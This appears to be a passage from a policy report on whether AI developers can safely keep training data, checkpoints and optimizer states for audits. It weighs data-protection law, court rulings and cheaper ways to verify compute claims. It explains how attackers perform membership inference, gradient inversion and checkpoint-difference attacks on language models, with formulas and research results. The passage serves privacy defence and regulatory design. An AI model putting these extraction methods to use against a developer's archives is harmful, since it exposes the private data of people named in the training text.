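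The risk of someone recovering text that the model saw only once can be very small. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a model with 140 million parameters on about 7 million texts, showing it each text once. They took 713 training texts that an attack had identified as likely training data, and calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each with the correct next 50. Even for the most exposed text, the chance was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker would also have to know the opening and recognise the right continuation. But the example run's model is almost 3,000 times larger, and larger models generally memorize more, so its developer can take only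 limited reassurance from this result.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and only wants to know whether the developer trained on it. The answer alone can be harmful if, for example, all the training texts are records of one clinic's patients. The attack relies on the fact that a model predicts a text better after training on it. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the attacker also needs to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. In the strongest attacks, the attacker estimates this by training many "reference" models, some with the text and some without. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 in each main attack.

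Researchers usually score such attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text the model was not trained on. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| Target of Hayes and colleagues' attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, each text seen once | 0.699 |
| 1 billion parameters, each text seen once | 0.553 |
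| 44 million parameters, full dataset seen once | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters, half the dataset seen twice | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters, dataset seen ten times | 0.797 |

Repetition clearly helps the attacker. Model size had no consistent effect when the data grew with the model, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack.

Attacks that save computation by not using reference models do much worse. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks of this kind on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None did significantly better than guessing. Earlier studies had reported much higher scores, but often on flawed tests. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as outside texts. A simple program that counted words, without using the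 model, correctly identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using training records. They took a checkpoint from the middle of a run and compared the texts used before it with those scheduled for later. Because the developer had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the model had seen them. A developer that keeps its checkpoints and data order can run the same test to measure its own model's leakage, which is one privacy argument for keeping these records, at least for a while.

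Failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety than successful attacks are of danger. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tools are not good enough to audit leakage from language models. The researchers adapted a strong attack to account for how each token depends on the ones before it, and the adapted version consistently outperformed the original without extra computation. Narrow datasets may also leak more than general web text. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 for models trained on DNA sequences.

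An attack that scores fairly well in a test can still be of little use in practice. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked highest, 713 were training texts, but so were half of all the candidates. If only one candidate in 100 had been in the training data, about 2.4% of the texts flagged by an equally strong signal would be training texts. An attacker with good reason to suspect that a particular person's file was included is in a much better position than one searching through a million names.

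The third approach reconstructs text from gradients. A gradient is the correction that the training algorithm calculates from a batch of text, with one number for each weight. The attacker starts with made-up text, calculates the gradient it would produce, and keeps changing the text until that gradient matches the real one. The attacker needs the real gradient and full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, according to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026). Most of this research concerns systems in which participants, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model by sending in gradients instead of their data.

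The recovered text can be close to the original when the batch is small. In larger batches, the contributions of different passages are mixed together. Li and Li (2026) still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 in *SOMP*, where older methods do much worse. The example run's later batches contained 16 million tokens, or about 2,000 passages of 8,000 tokens each. That is well beyond what Li and Li tested, though the batch size from which text can be recovered has been rising.

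Training logs don't normally include gradients, but resumable checkpoints come close. One of the two running averages in the optimizer state is an average of recent gradients. At each step, the software multiplies the old average m by a fixed number β, often 0.9, and adds (1 − β) times the new gradient g:

m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × g

An attacker with the optimizer states from just before and just after a step can solve the optimizer's update equation for g, the batch's gradient. The result is exact, apart from any overall scaling the software applied. If the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the attacker gets only a blend of gradients, weighted mostly toward the last 20 or so batches.

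Weights alone reveal less. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) shows that two consecutive training states reveal the exact direction of the update. Its method also estimated the size of a single step to within 6–8% by fitting a smooth curve through weights saved 250 to 1,000 steps apart. But such a curve follows the general trend of training and probably contains little information about any one batch.

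Weights can also be used to find substitute training data without recovering anybody's text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and used the difference to select public web documents that would have a similar effect. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with random documents and 88% with expert data. The method is more useful to a rival than to somebody looking for private information, because all the documents it finds are already public.

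### Two checkpoints a few steps apart

An attacker can learn more about training data from two checkpoints of a model than from one, as an example with averages shows. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 1,000 employees, $30,000, then hires one more person and publishes the new average, $30,070. Neither average reveals anyone's salary by itself, but together they reveal the new employee's, because 1,001 × 30,070 − 1,000 × 30,000 = $100,070. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to explain its results. On a set of small clothing photographs, the paper's attack identified the examples used in an update with 52% accuracy from the updated model alone, barely better than a coin toss, and with 79% accuracy when it also had the earlier model.

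*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) treats training as a weighted moving average, in which each step pulls the model's weights towards the current batch and the influence of older batches fades. On this account, the final model retains almost nothing specific to the early batches, which makes it safer in that respect. A checkpoint saved just after an early batch may retain a good deal, so a developer that keeps every checkpoint also keeps traces that later training would have largely removed.

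Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measured the fading. They trained a 124-million-parameter model and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. For each stretch of data d and each checkpoint W, they calculated

memorization = average loss on text held back from training − loss on d

Memorization of a stretch of training data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then declined. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models, more clearly in one with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

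The memorization test was developed to catch developers who forge training records. If a developer claims to have trained a model on certain data between two checkpoints, an auditor can check a 1% sample of that data for the expected jump in memorization, which takes far less computation than replaying the training. But a thief who has both checkpoints can run the same calculation on any text to look for signs that the model was trained on it in that interval. The thief's result would be less reliable than the auditor's, because the signal is much weaker for one text than for the average of thousands. A method that removed this leakage completely would also prevent auditors from using the test.

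Two snapshots can also help an attacker who doesn't know what to look for. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained one model on comments from the website Reddit and another on the same comments plus messages from a discussion group about the Middle East. They scored each possible phrase by how much more probable its tokens had become:

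score = sum over the tokens of (probability in the new model − probability in the old model)

Given only the word "Turkey", their search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. That phrase appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. It was not in the first 10,000 results when they searched the new model alone. In other tests, they planted five-token phrases in the data and recovered some that made up only about one in a million tokens.

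Some information about a training batch can be read from neighbouring checkpoints without statistical analysis. A language model has a table with a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and a batch that lacks a token produces no correction to that token's row. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the first two checkpoints of Pythia models and identified which rare tokens were missing from the first batch. This tells an attacker little about any one person, since most names consist of several common tokens.

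A saved early checkpoint can also reduce the computation needed for membership inference by partly replacing a reference model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) proposes an attack that compares a text's score on the finished model with the scores of similar texts on an early checkpoint. The paper presents the method mainly as a tool for developers to audit themselves, because outsiders can rarely get the early checkpoint, but a thief who has taken the archive would have it.

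The leak shrinks quickly as more training separates the checkpoints. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues continued training the second model on more public text, equal in size to the original dataset, the score of a planted phrase fell from 3.27 out of a possible 5 to 0.26. In the example run, one step of training uses 16 million tokens, so a five-token phrase that occurs once makes up one part in 3.2 million of the text between consecutive checkpoints. That is about a third of the lowest concentration they tested. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the phrase makes up one part in 3.2 billion, and there is no evidence that anyone could find it. However, all these measurements come from models of at most 1 billion parameters, and the most alarming date from 2019 and 2022.

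Deleting a person's data can make it easier to recover. If a developer retrains a model without that data at the person's request, the old and new models differ only by the data removed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warn that anyone with both models can search for that difference. A developer that archives the old model as a training record alongside its replacement creates this risk.

### What differential privacy changes and costs

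Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model. At each step, the software caps the size of each example's gradient, adds the capped gradients together and mixes in random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example, and any set O of models that training might produce. The guarantee is

Pr[training on D gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] + δ

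where δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is close to zero, an attacker can hardly tell whether the example was there. At ε = 5 the two probabilities may differ by a factor of about 148. If one person's text is spread over ten examples, the ε that applies to that person is ten times larger.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained small models with differential privacy and looked again for a planted phrase. Its score fell from 3.94 to less than 0.003. But the models also predicted fewer next words correctly, down from about 23% to 12% at ε = 5 and 13% at ε = 111. They mostly produced the most common words, so they would be expected not to reveal the phrase. At ε = 111, the formal guarantee is meaningless because e^111 is more than 10^48, so the only evidence of protection is the experimental result. Jagielski and colleagues also found strong protection at small values of ε and only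 modest protection at large ones.

Those language models were trained on fewer than a million tokens. A large developer today would probably lose less accuracy, because with far more data each step can average over more examples, which reduces the effect of the noise. It would still have to cap each example's gradient separately. In 2019, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues considered this too resource-intensive for large models.

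Differential privacy can cover every checkpoint and optimizer state a developer stores from a training run, because the software adds noise before it updates the model or the optimizer state. It does not protect the stored text. Replay also complicates its use, because an auditor who repeats part of the run needs the same noise, and the developer therefore has to record the random seed that generated it. A thief who takes the seed along with the checkpoints can regenerate the noise and subtract it, so the developer would have to store the seed separately and guard it at least as closely as the data.

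### Images that nobody may keep

LAION-5B, the collection in which someone found their medical records, is a list of links to about 5 billion captioned images. The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained image generators on parts of it. In December 2023 LAION, the organisation behind the list, took it down after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, leaving out the links to the detected images.

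That fixed the list, but not the copies that developers had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them, and it could only cover images that somebody had detected. Knowingly possessing such images is a crime in most countries, and a duty to keep training records is unlikely to be a defence. A developer that stores its training images for years must therefore expect someone to eventually identify a file in the archive that the developer has to report and destroy.

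Destroying a few files should only slightly reduce the archive's value as evidence. Choi and colleagues concede that any affordable check will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few examples. Forgers could exploit this, but it also means that replaying the training without a handful of images would probably still produce a model close enough to the stored checkpoint. The developer needs to leave a blank in place of each deleted image so that the later batches don't shift.

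Their scheme for fixing the data order also still works after a deletion. It derives the order from the hashes of all the training examples, and an auditor can check the order from the hashes alone. The developer can destroy the image and keep its hash, along with a dated note saying who ordered the deletion and why. Without the note, an auditor could not tell a lawful deletion from an attempt to hide what the model had trained on.

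## How long data-protection law allows training data to be kept for audit

After removing illegal images from its archive, a developer still has to justify keeping the rest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, doesn't set a fixed number of years. The permitted period depends on what the data is for, so a developer might be allowed to keep the example run's 62 TB of text for one kind of audit but not for another.

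The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, and to companies elsewhere when they use personal data in connection with offering services to people in the EU. Most duties fall on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the developer. A controller that breaks the basic principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

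### Purpose sets the clock

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for an archive. Data minimisation limits a controller to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation lets it keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, after which it must delete or anonymise the data. The controller must also be able to prove that it complied.

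In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU applied storage limitation to a forgotten database. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer records into a test database in 2018 to deal with a technical fault, and then left the copy there. About a year and a half later, a well-meaning hacker accessed the data of some 322,000 people. The Court accepted that testing and repair could be compatible with Digi's original reasons for collecting the records, but held that Digi could keep the copy only for as long as the tests and repairs took. A training archive kept after its last planned audit would be in much the same position.

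Article 5 of the GDPR allows longer storage for "archiving purposes in the public interest", but this almost certainly doesn't cover files that a company holds for an inspector. The recitals describe public-interest archives as the work of bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting value to the public.

### Why a voluntary archive is weaker than a statutory one

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The European duties to keep AI documentation for ten years don't cover raw text or checkpoints, so a developer that stores those for future auditors does so voluntarily. Its most likely basis is "legitimate interests". *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, restates the three conditions for using this basis.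 The controller must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A developer's interest in being able to prove what it has done seems legitimate. The second condition is usually harder to meet, because a less intrusive record may prove the same thing.

A law that required the archive would change the developer's position considerably.

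| Question | Voluntary archive | Archive that EU or member-state law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | Legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c) |
| Can a person object? | Yes, and the developer needs compelling grounds to carry on | No |
| Can a person have data erased? | Often, if an objection succeeds or the purpose has ended | Not while the law requires the developer to keep it |
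| Who sets the period? | The developer, which must justify it | The legislature |
| Health, religion and other sensitive data | The developer needs a separate exception under Article 9 | The statute should supply one, with safeguards |

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a developer refuse to erase personal data, but only as far as keeping it is necessary to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The exception for claims would help a developer that keeps its training text because authors have sued it or threatened in writing to do so. It probably wouldn't cover a developer with only a general fear of lawsuits, since any company could then keep all its data indefinitely.

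The AI Office's power to request further information doesn't oblige a developer to keep anything, so a voluntary archive remains voluntary. American statutes can't create the legal obligation either, because Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires it to come from EU law or a member state's law. If California required developers to keep whole training transcripts, a developer subject to the GDPR would still have to rely on legitimate interests for the personal data in them.

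Article 6(3) also requires the law to serve a public interest and be proportionate to it. The French regulator CNIL adds in *AI system development* (2026) that a legal obligation can serve as a basis only if it is sufficiently precise. A clause telling developers to "keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance" would probably fail, because it doesn't specify whether the raw text is included. The drafter should name the classes of record, the claim auditors will use them to check, the event that starts the retention period, the length of that period, and the people who may open the archive. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive does this fairly well. It requires banks to keep copies of identity checks and transaction records for five years after the customer leaves, then delete the personal data, unless national law adds up to five more years.

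Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters unless one of its own exceptions applies. A legal obligation, which can justify processing under Article 6, is not one of those exceptions. There is an exception for substantial public interest, but only where a law provides for it and includes specific safeguards. A statute that requires developers to keep training data but lacks such a provision could therefore require them to keep data that Article 9 prohibits them from holding.

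### The French test, applied to the example run

CNIL has published the most useful guidance on keeping training data for audits. The rule in CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) is that a developer should in principle delete training data once the people building the system no longer need it for their daily work. It may keep data longer for maintenance, which includes audits and measuring bias, on these conditions:

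- General information about the data, such as documentation or statistics on its distribution, would not achieve a similar result.
- The developer keeps only the data it needs, after sorting it and replacing identifying details where possible.
- It stores that data physically or logically apart from the working training data, with access for authorised staff only.
- It strengthens the security.
- It sets a limited period that a real need justifies.

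The retention period can run from a few months to several years, but CNIL links the longer periods to data that carries little risk to people. For data from open sources, the developer must also take account of any retention period the source has set. A new round of development or maintenance never justifies extending the period indefinitely.

CNIL had safety and bias audits in mind, where the auditor often wants to examine the content of the text. The first condition is harder to meet for an audit of computing power, because someone counting operations has little interest in what the text is about. The example run's developer admits to a total well above the EU's threshold, so there is no case for keeping the text if the only question is whether the threshold applies.

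The answer changes if the developer would profit from faking its claim. Suppose it reported 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The token count would then be in dispute, and replay would be the strongest way to check it. Replay requires the original batches, so statistics about the data would not be enough, and the developer could meet CNIL's first condition.

The developer would still have trouble with the second if it kept everything. At the example run's later batch size of 16 million tokens, a stretch of 1,000 steps takes up 64 GB, and 20 stretches take up about 1.3 TB, or 2% of the text. If an auditor chose 20 stretches after training ended, the developer could then delete the other 98%, unless something else required keeping it. Sampling works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which stretches the auditor will choose, so it has to hold all 62 TB until then. That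 is a good reason to keep the full text for some weeks or months, but a weak one for keeping it for ten years.

CNIL recommends replacing names with codes where possible, but that would ruin this kind of archive, because replaying training on changed text produces different weights. The developer would instead have to restrict access more tightly and keep the data for less time. For raw web text that may include passports and medical records, a year or two tied to a scheduled audit looks defensible. Ten years looks very hard to defend under CNIL's test unless a statute requires it.

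As long as a developer keeps the text, it must also respond to people who ask for a copy of their data or ask for it to be erased. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL accepts that a developer often cannot find a person in a huge body of text, and suggests asking the requester for the addresses of the web pages concerned and looking them up in an index. The developer may withhold information that would reveal its trade secrets. If it cannot identify the people in its training data, it need not keep the data just to answer such requests.

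Developers may worry more about the effect on the model. If a model falls under the GDPR, CNIL treats retraining as the default way to honour a successful request for erasure, "provided you still hold the training data". A developer may save up requests and retrain periodically, or use output filters instead if it can show that retraining would be disproportionate. It could usually show this for a run as large as the example. But a developer that has deleted its training data doesn't have to, so CNIL's guidance gives developers a reason to delete the data an auditor would like them to keep. It is unclear whether data locked away for auditors alone counts as data the developer still holds.

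### Whether a checkpoint is personal data

If the developer deletes the text and keeps the checkpoints, the storage limit still applies to any checkpoint that counts as personal data. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, but CNIL reads the opinion as bringing most models trained on personal data under the GDPR, and considers this generally true of large language models trained on public sources.

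Hamburg's data-protection commissioner had taken the opposite view five months earlier, arguing that a language model stores fragments and the relations between them, not personal data. That argument is reasonable for most of the weights but much weaker for passages that a model can reproduce word for word, and memorization experiments show that such passages exist.

Anonymity is harder to establish for an archive than for a single released model. The example run might have about 1,150 checkpoints, and a finding that the final one is anonymous wouldn't show that the others are. Earlier checkpoints, pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and optimizer states can all expose more than the final weights do, so a developer that relies on anonymity to keep the series would need to test all of them.

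The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, contains a method that suits such tests. To check whether an inference about a person comes from that person's record, an assessor can make one version of the data from the original dataset and another from a copy without the record. If the inference works only on the first version, the data relates to that person. Differential privacy and the strongest membership-inference attacks are based on a similar comparison. Nobody will retrain a 405-billion-parameter model to make this comparison for one person, so in practice the developer would have to argue from much smaller models.

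Under the draft, an assessor can also normally assume that people will obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as earlier breaches or weak protection. If the estimates of laboratory security are right and a capable state could steal the checkpoints, the developer has to consider what that state could extract from them. The EDPB adds that the likelihood of identification usually grows as techniques improve, and that data becomes personal again once that likelihood is no longer insignificant. A developer that relies on a test from the first year to store checkpoints for ten years is therefore taking a considerable risk.

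### Taking out the names before the auditor arrives

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal for everyone. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers that only the Board could match to people. If the recipient has no means reasonably likely to identify the commenters, the data may be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal for the sender. The ruling has encouraged companies to think that they can take data out of the GDPR by replacing names with codes.

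The Court still held that the Board should have told people, when it collected their comments, that Deloitte might receive them, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. By the same reasoning, a developer that collects chats from users and expects to show them to an auditor should mention the auditor in its privacy notice.

The ruling is of limited help with an auditor. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB distinguishes recipients who work independently from those who work on the controller's behalf. A firm hired to store records on the developer's instructions is in the second group, so any data that is personal for the developer is also personal for the firm. For an independent auditor, whether the data is personal can be judged from the auditor's own perspective. But if the law gives that auditor a right to demand the information needed to identify people, the EDPB counts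 this as a means reasonably likely to be used. A contract forbidding identification isn't enough on its own, since the parties can revise or ignore it.

Replacing identifiers with codes does not protect most of the example run's data, because a person's name and story can appear anywhere in free text, and searching for a distinctive sentence online may lead to its author. Pseudonyms are more useful for the small records: the user numbers attached to conversations, the identities of contractors who wrote training examples, and the engineers named in incident notes. A replay rarely depends on these identifiers, so the developer can replace them with little loss of evidential value.

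The draft explicitly states that making an anonymous copy does not satisfy the storage limitation principle if the controller keeps the source data. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data without treating them separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset.

### Drafts that favour deletion, and a reform that may not

The EDPB's draft on web scraping has no section on storage limitation, but much of it encourages early deletion. It lists deleting or anonymising unnecessary data "as soon as possible" among the measures that can shift the balance of interests in a developer's favour. A shorter storage period can also help protect people whom the developer has not informed individually, as is usual with scraped text.

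The EDPB's guidance on sensitive data is the hardest for an archivist to follow. The EDPB accepts that scraping will collect some sensitive data by accident. It suggests, by analogy with a 2019 ruling on search engines, that the prohibition in Article 9 may apply to a developer only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". One condition is that the developer deletes such data from its datasets immediately after collection or as soon as it identifies the data, including when a person's request plausibly points to it. A developer that meets this condition can't keep an exact copy of its training data for long. It has to record each deletion, as it would for an illegal image, and accept that the archive will accumulate many small gaps.

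Some of the draft's recommendations make an archive easier to audit, such as recording when the developer scraped each item and publishing searchable lists of sources. The draft is not yet final, and according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), the consultation on both July drafts ends on October 30, 2026.

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. Under its original text, information would not have counted as personal for a company that could not identify the person, even if somebody else could. The GDPR would then not have applied to some coded archives in the hands of the auditors who received them. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).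 White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the current definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation.

A proposed exception for sensitive data in AI development could matter more for archives. In the Commission's version, a developer that finds such data in its training set must remove it, but if removal would take disproportionate effort, it may instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would restrict archives less than the EDPB's draft, but it could also keep the data from outside auditors, who are presumably third parties. The Council wants more safeguards on this exception, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), while the campaign group noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" in the position (*AI*,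 2026).

Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a split in the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, has delayed that work. The simplification measures Parliament approved in June, described in its *AI Act* (2026), belong to a separate package on the AI Act. For now, developers have to plan around the GDPR as it stands.

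### How a court would test a blanket duty

A legislature could settle much of this by ordering developers to keep all their training data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that imposed a similar duty on telephone and internet companies, which had to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years.

The Court accepted that the directive had a proper aim, fighting serious crime, and that the records could serve it, but objected to the directive's design. The duty to keep records covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no conceivable link to crime. The directive set no adequate conditions for access and required no prior review by a court or independent body. Its retention periods took no account of how long each kind of data would be useful. Companies could weigh the cost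 of security when deciding how well to protect the records, and the directive did not ensure that they would destroy the records when the retention period ended or keep them inside the EU.

The Court continued to reject general retention in later cases, even when the laws were better drafted. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it rejected national laws of the same type, and in *SpaceNet* (2022) it rejected a German law that had cut the retention periods to ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data. But it allows states to order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security. Since 2024 it has also allowed them to require general retention of internet addresses to pursue ordinary offences such as copyright infringement, if providers keep the addresses strictly apart from other data so that nobody can reconstruct a person's private life.

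Training data differs from phone records in ways that may limit how far these rulings apply to it. Phone records are valuable to the police because they are organised by person and show how each one lives. Training text is not organised by person, much of it is already public, and an auditor who replays a training run has no interest in anyone named in it. The later rulings also rest partly on a directive about electronic communications, which doesn't govern the training of models. A closer precedent may be *Worten* (2013), in which the Court allowed Portugal to require employers to keep working-time records readily available to labour inspectors, as far as the inspectors needed them for their work.

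A training archive consists entirely of content, which counts against it. In 2014 the Court noted in the old directive's favour that companies did not have to keep the content of communications. If the developer trains on its users' conversations, some of the archive's content is private, and the comparison with phone records is strong for that part.

A duty to keep selected batches until an audit is over would probably survive a legal challenge, provided that the statute also set rules for access, security and destruction. A duty to keep every token for ten years probably would not, because it would be hard to justify as necessary. If replaying a small sample proves nearly as much, a court will ask why the developer must hold everybody's data for a decade. Regulators could answer that they may only learn years later which run they should have examined, but the Court was not persuaded when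 the police made a similar argument about phone records.

When a law requires an archive for one purpose, people may later ask for it for another. Swedish law requires building firms to keep a register of the staff on site so that tax inspectors can check it. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a customer disputing a bill wanted the register as evidence of how many hours the builders had worked. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order disclosure, but must first weigh the workers' interests and consider limiting what the other side sees. Litigants, and perhaps the police, would likewise try to use a training archive built for compute audits.

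### When a court orders the records kept

Litigation can also override a deletion schedule. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and lawyers call the resulting instruction to staff a litigation hold. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.

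In the copyright case *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, until further notice. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days, and data that privacy laws required OpenAI to erase. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were the most likely to delete their chats. The order did not affect API users with a no-retention agreement or ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

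OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, almost none of whom had any connection to the case. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang rejected that description and refused the request, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties then agreed to end the order, and Wang approved their agreement in October. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs from September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. Wang later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

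For European users, OpenAI couldn't treat the order to keep deleted chats as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because an American court issued it. The exception for legal claims fits better, since it isn't limited to claims in Europe, but it covers only what is necessary for the claim. Keeping every user's deleted chats worldwide is hard to justify under that limit.

Chat logs are training records only if the developer trains on them, but a court could equally order a developer to preserve training data, which is the central evidence in a copyright case. Deleting that data early is also risky. In the same group of cases, authors questioned OpenAI about two collections of books it had deleted in 2022, which they believed came from a pirate library. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion. A developer can explain a missing dataset much more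 easily if it has a written deletion schedule, follows it before any dispute arises, and suspends it once one does.

### Britain and the United States

The UK GDPR still contains the same principles of minimisation and storage limitation. The main difference for an archive is that a legal obligation must come from domestic law, so a duty in an EU statute would not count in Britain. British courts may take account of *EDPS v SRB* but do not have to follow it.

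The United States has no general federal limit on how long companies may store personal data, though federal rules forbid online services from keeping children's data indefinitely. California's privacy act forbids covered businesses from keeping personal information longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. However, the act doesn't cover lawfully public information, which probably exempts much scraped web text, and it lets businesses keep data that another law requires them to keep.

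American regulators can require companies to delete more than European regulators usually have. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had built with its users' photos. A similar order against a large developer would cover its checkpoints as well as its data, so an auditor who still needed them would have to ask for an exception before the deletion deadline.

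## Choosing which records to keep, in what detail and for how long

A duty to keep named records for a stated purpose is more likely to survive in court than a duty to keep everything, and it leaves less for a thief to take. A drafter can work one out in four steps:

1. State the claim that an auditor will check.
2. Find the least revealing record that supports the claim, which amounts to applying CNIL's necessity test to one record at a time.
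3. Set how long the developer must keep that record.
4. Name the event that ends the period, such as the auditor's approval of a stretch of training, and who must delete the record when it happens.

### What each claim needs

To check a claim that the example run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, an auditor needs the model's dimensions, the token count and the hardware time. These are in the configuration file, the metric log and the scheduler log, so the auditor does not need any of the 62 TB of training text.

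Records of hardware time can also help show that no other large run took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors confirm what they can, partly by re-running some of the declared work, and the data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or about a week on a cluster of 16,384 chips. If the developer can account for all but a few days of the cluster's time, it cannot have hidden a run above the threshold there.

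A developer can log the right hours in the register but lie about what the chips were doing. Proving that the reported run produced the model requires replaying the run with the exact data it used.

There may be a cheaper option between the two. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer publishes hashes throughout the run and an independent device records the traffic between the machines. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if the file changes. A developer that wanted to under-report its computing power could train a wider or deeper model than it declared, or train for more steps or on more data. A wider model's weight arrays would have the wrong shape, a deeper model would not fit the published hashes of its layers, and extra steps would appear in the traffic count.

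If a developer trained on more data than it declared, some batches would contain text that is not on its declared list. If it used α times the data it declared, checking Q random batches would reveal undeclared text with probability 1 − α^−Q. If the example run's developer hid enough data to report 9 × 10^24 operations, it would have used about 4.2 times what it declared, and checking four random batches would reveal this with a probability above 99%. Those four batches hold about 256 MB of text.

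Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute claim this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 random checks of whole training steps. Nobody has built the system or demonstrated its hardest component, a proof covering the full training calculation of a large language model. But the estimates differ enough that a drafter should know which claim matters before asking for records.

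### Whether a total is worth checking

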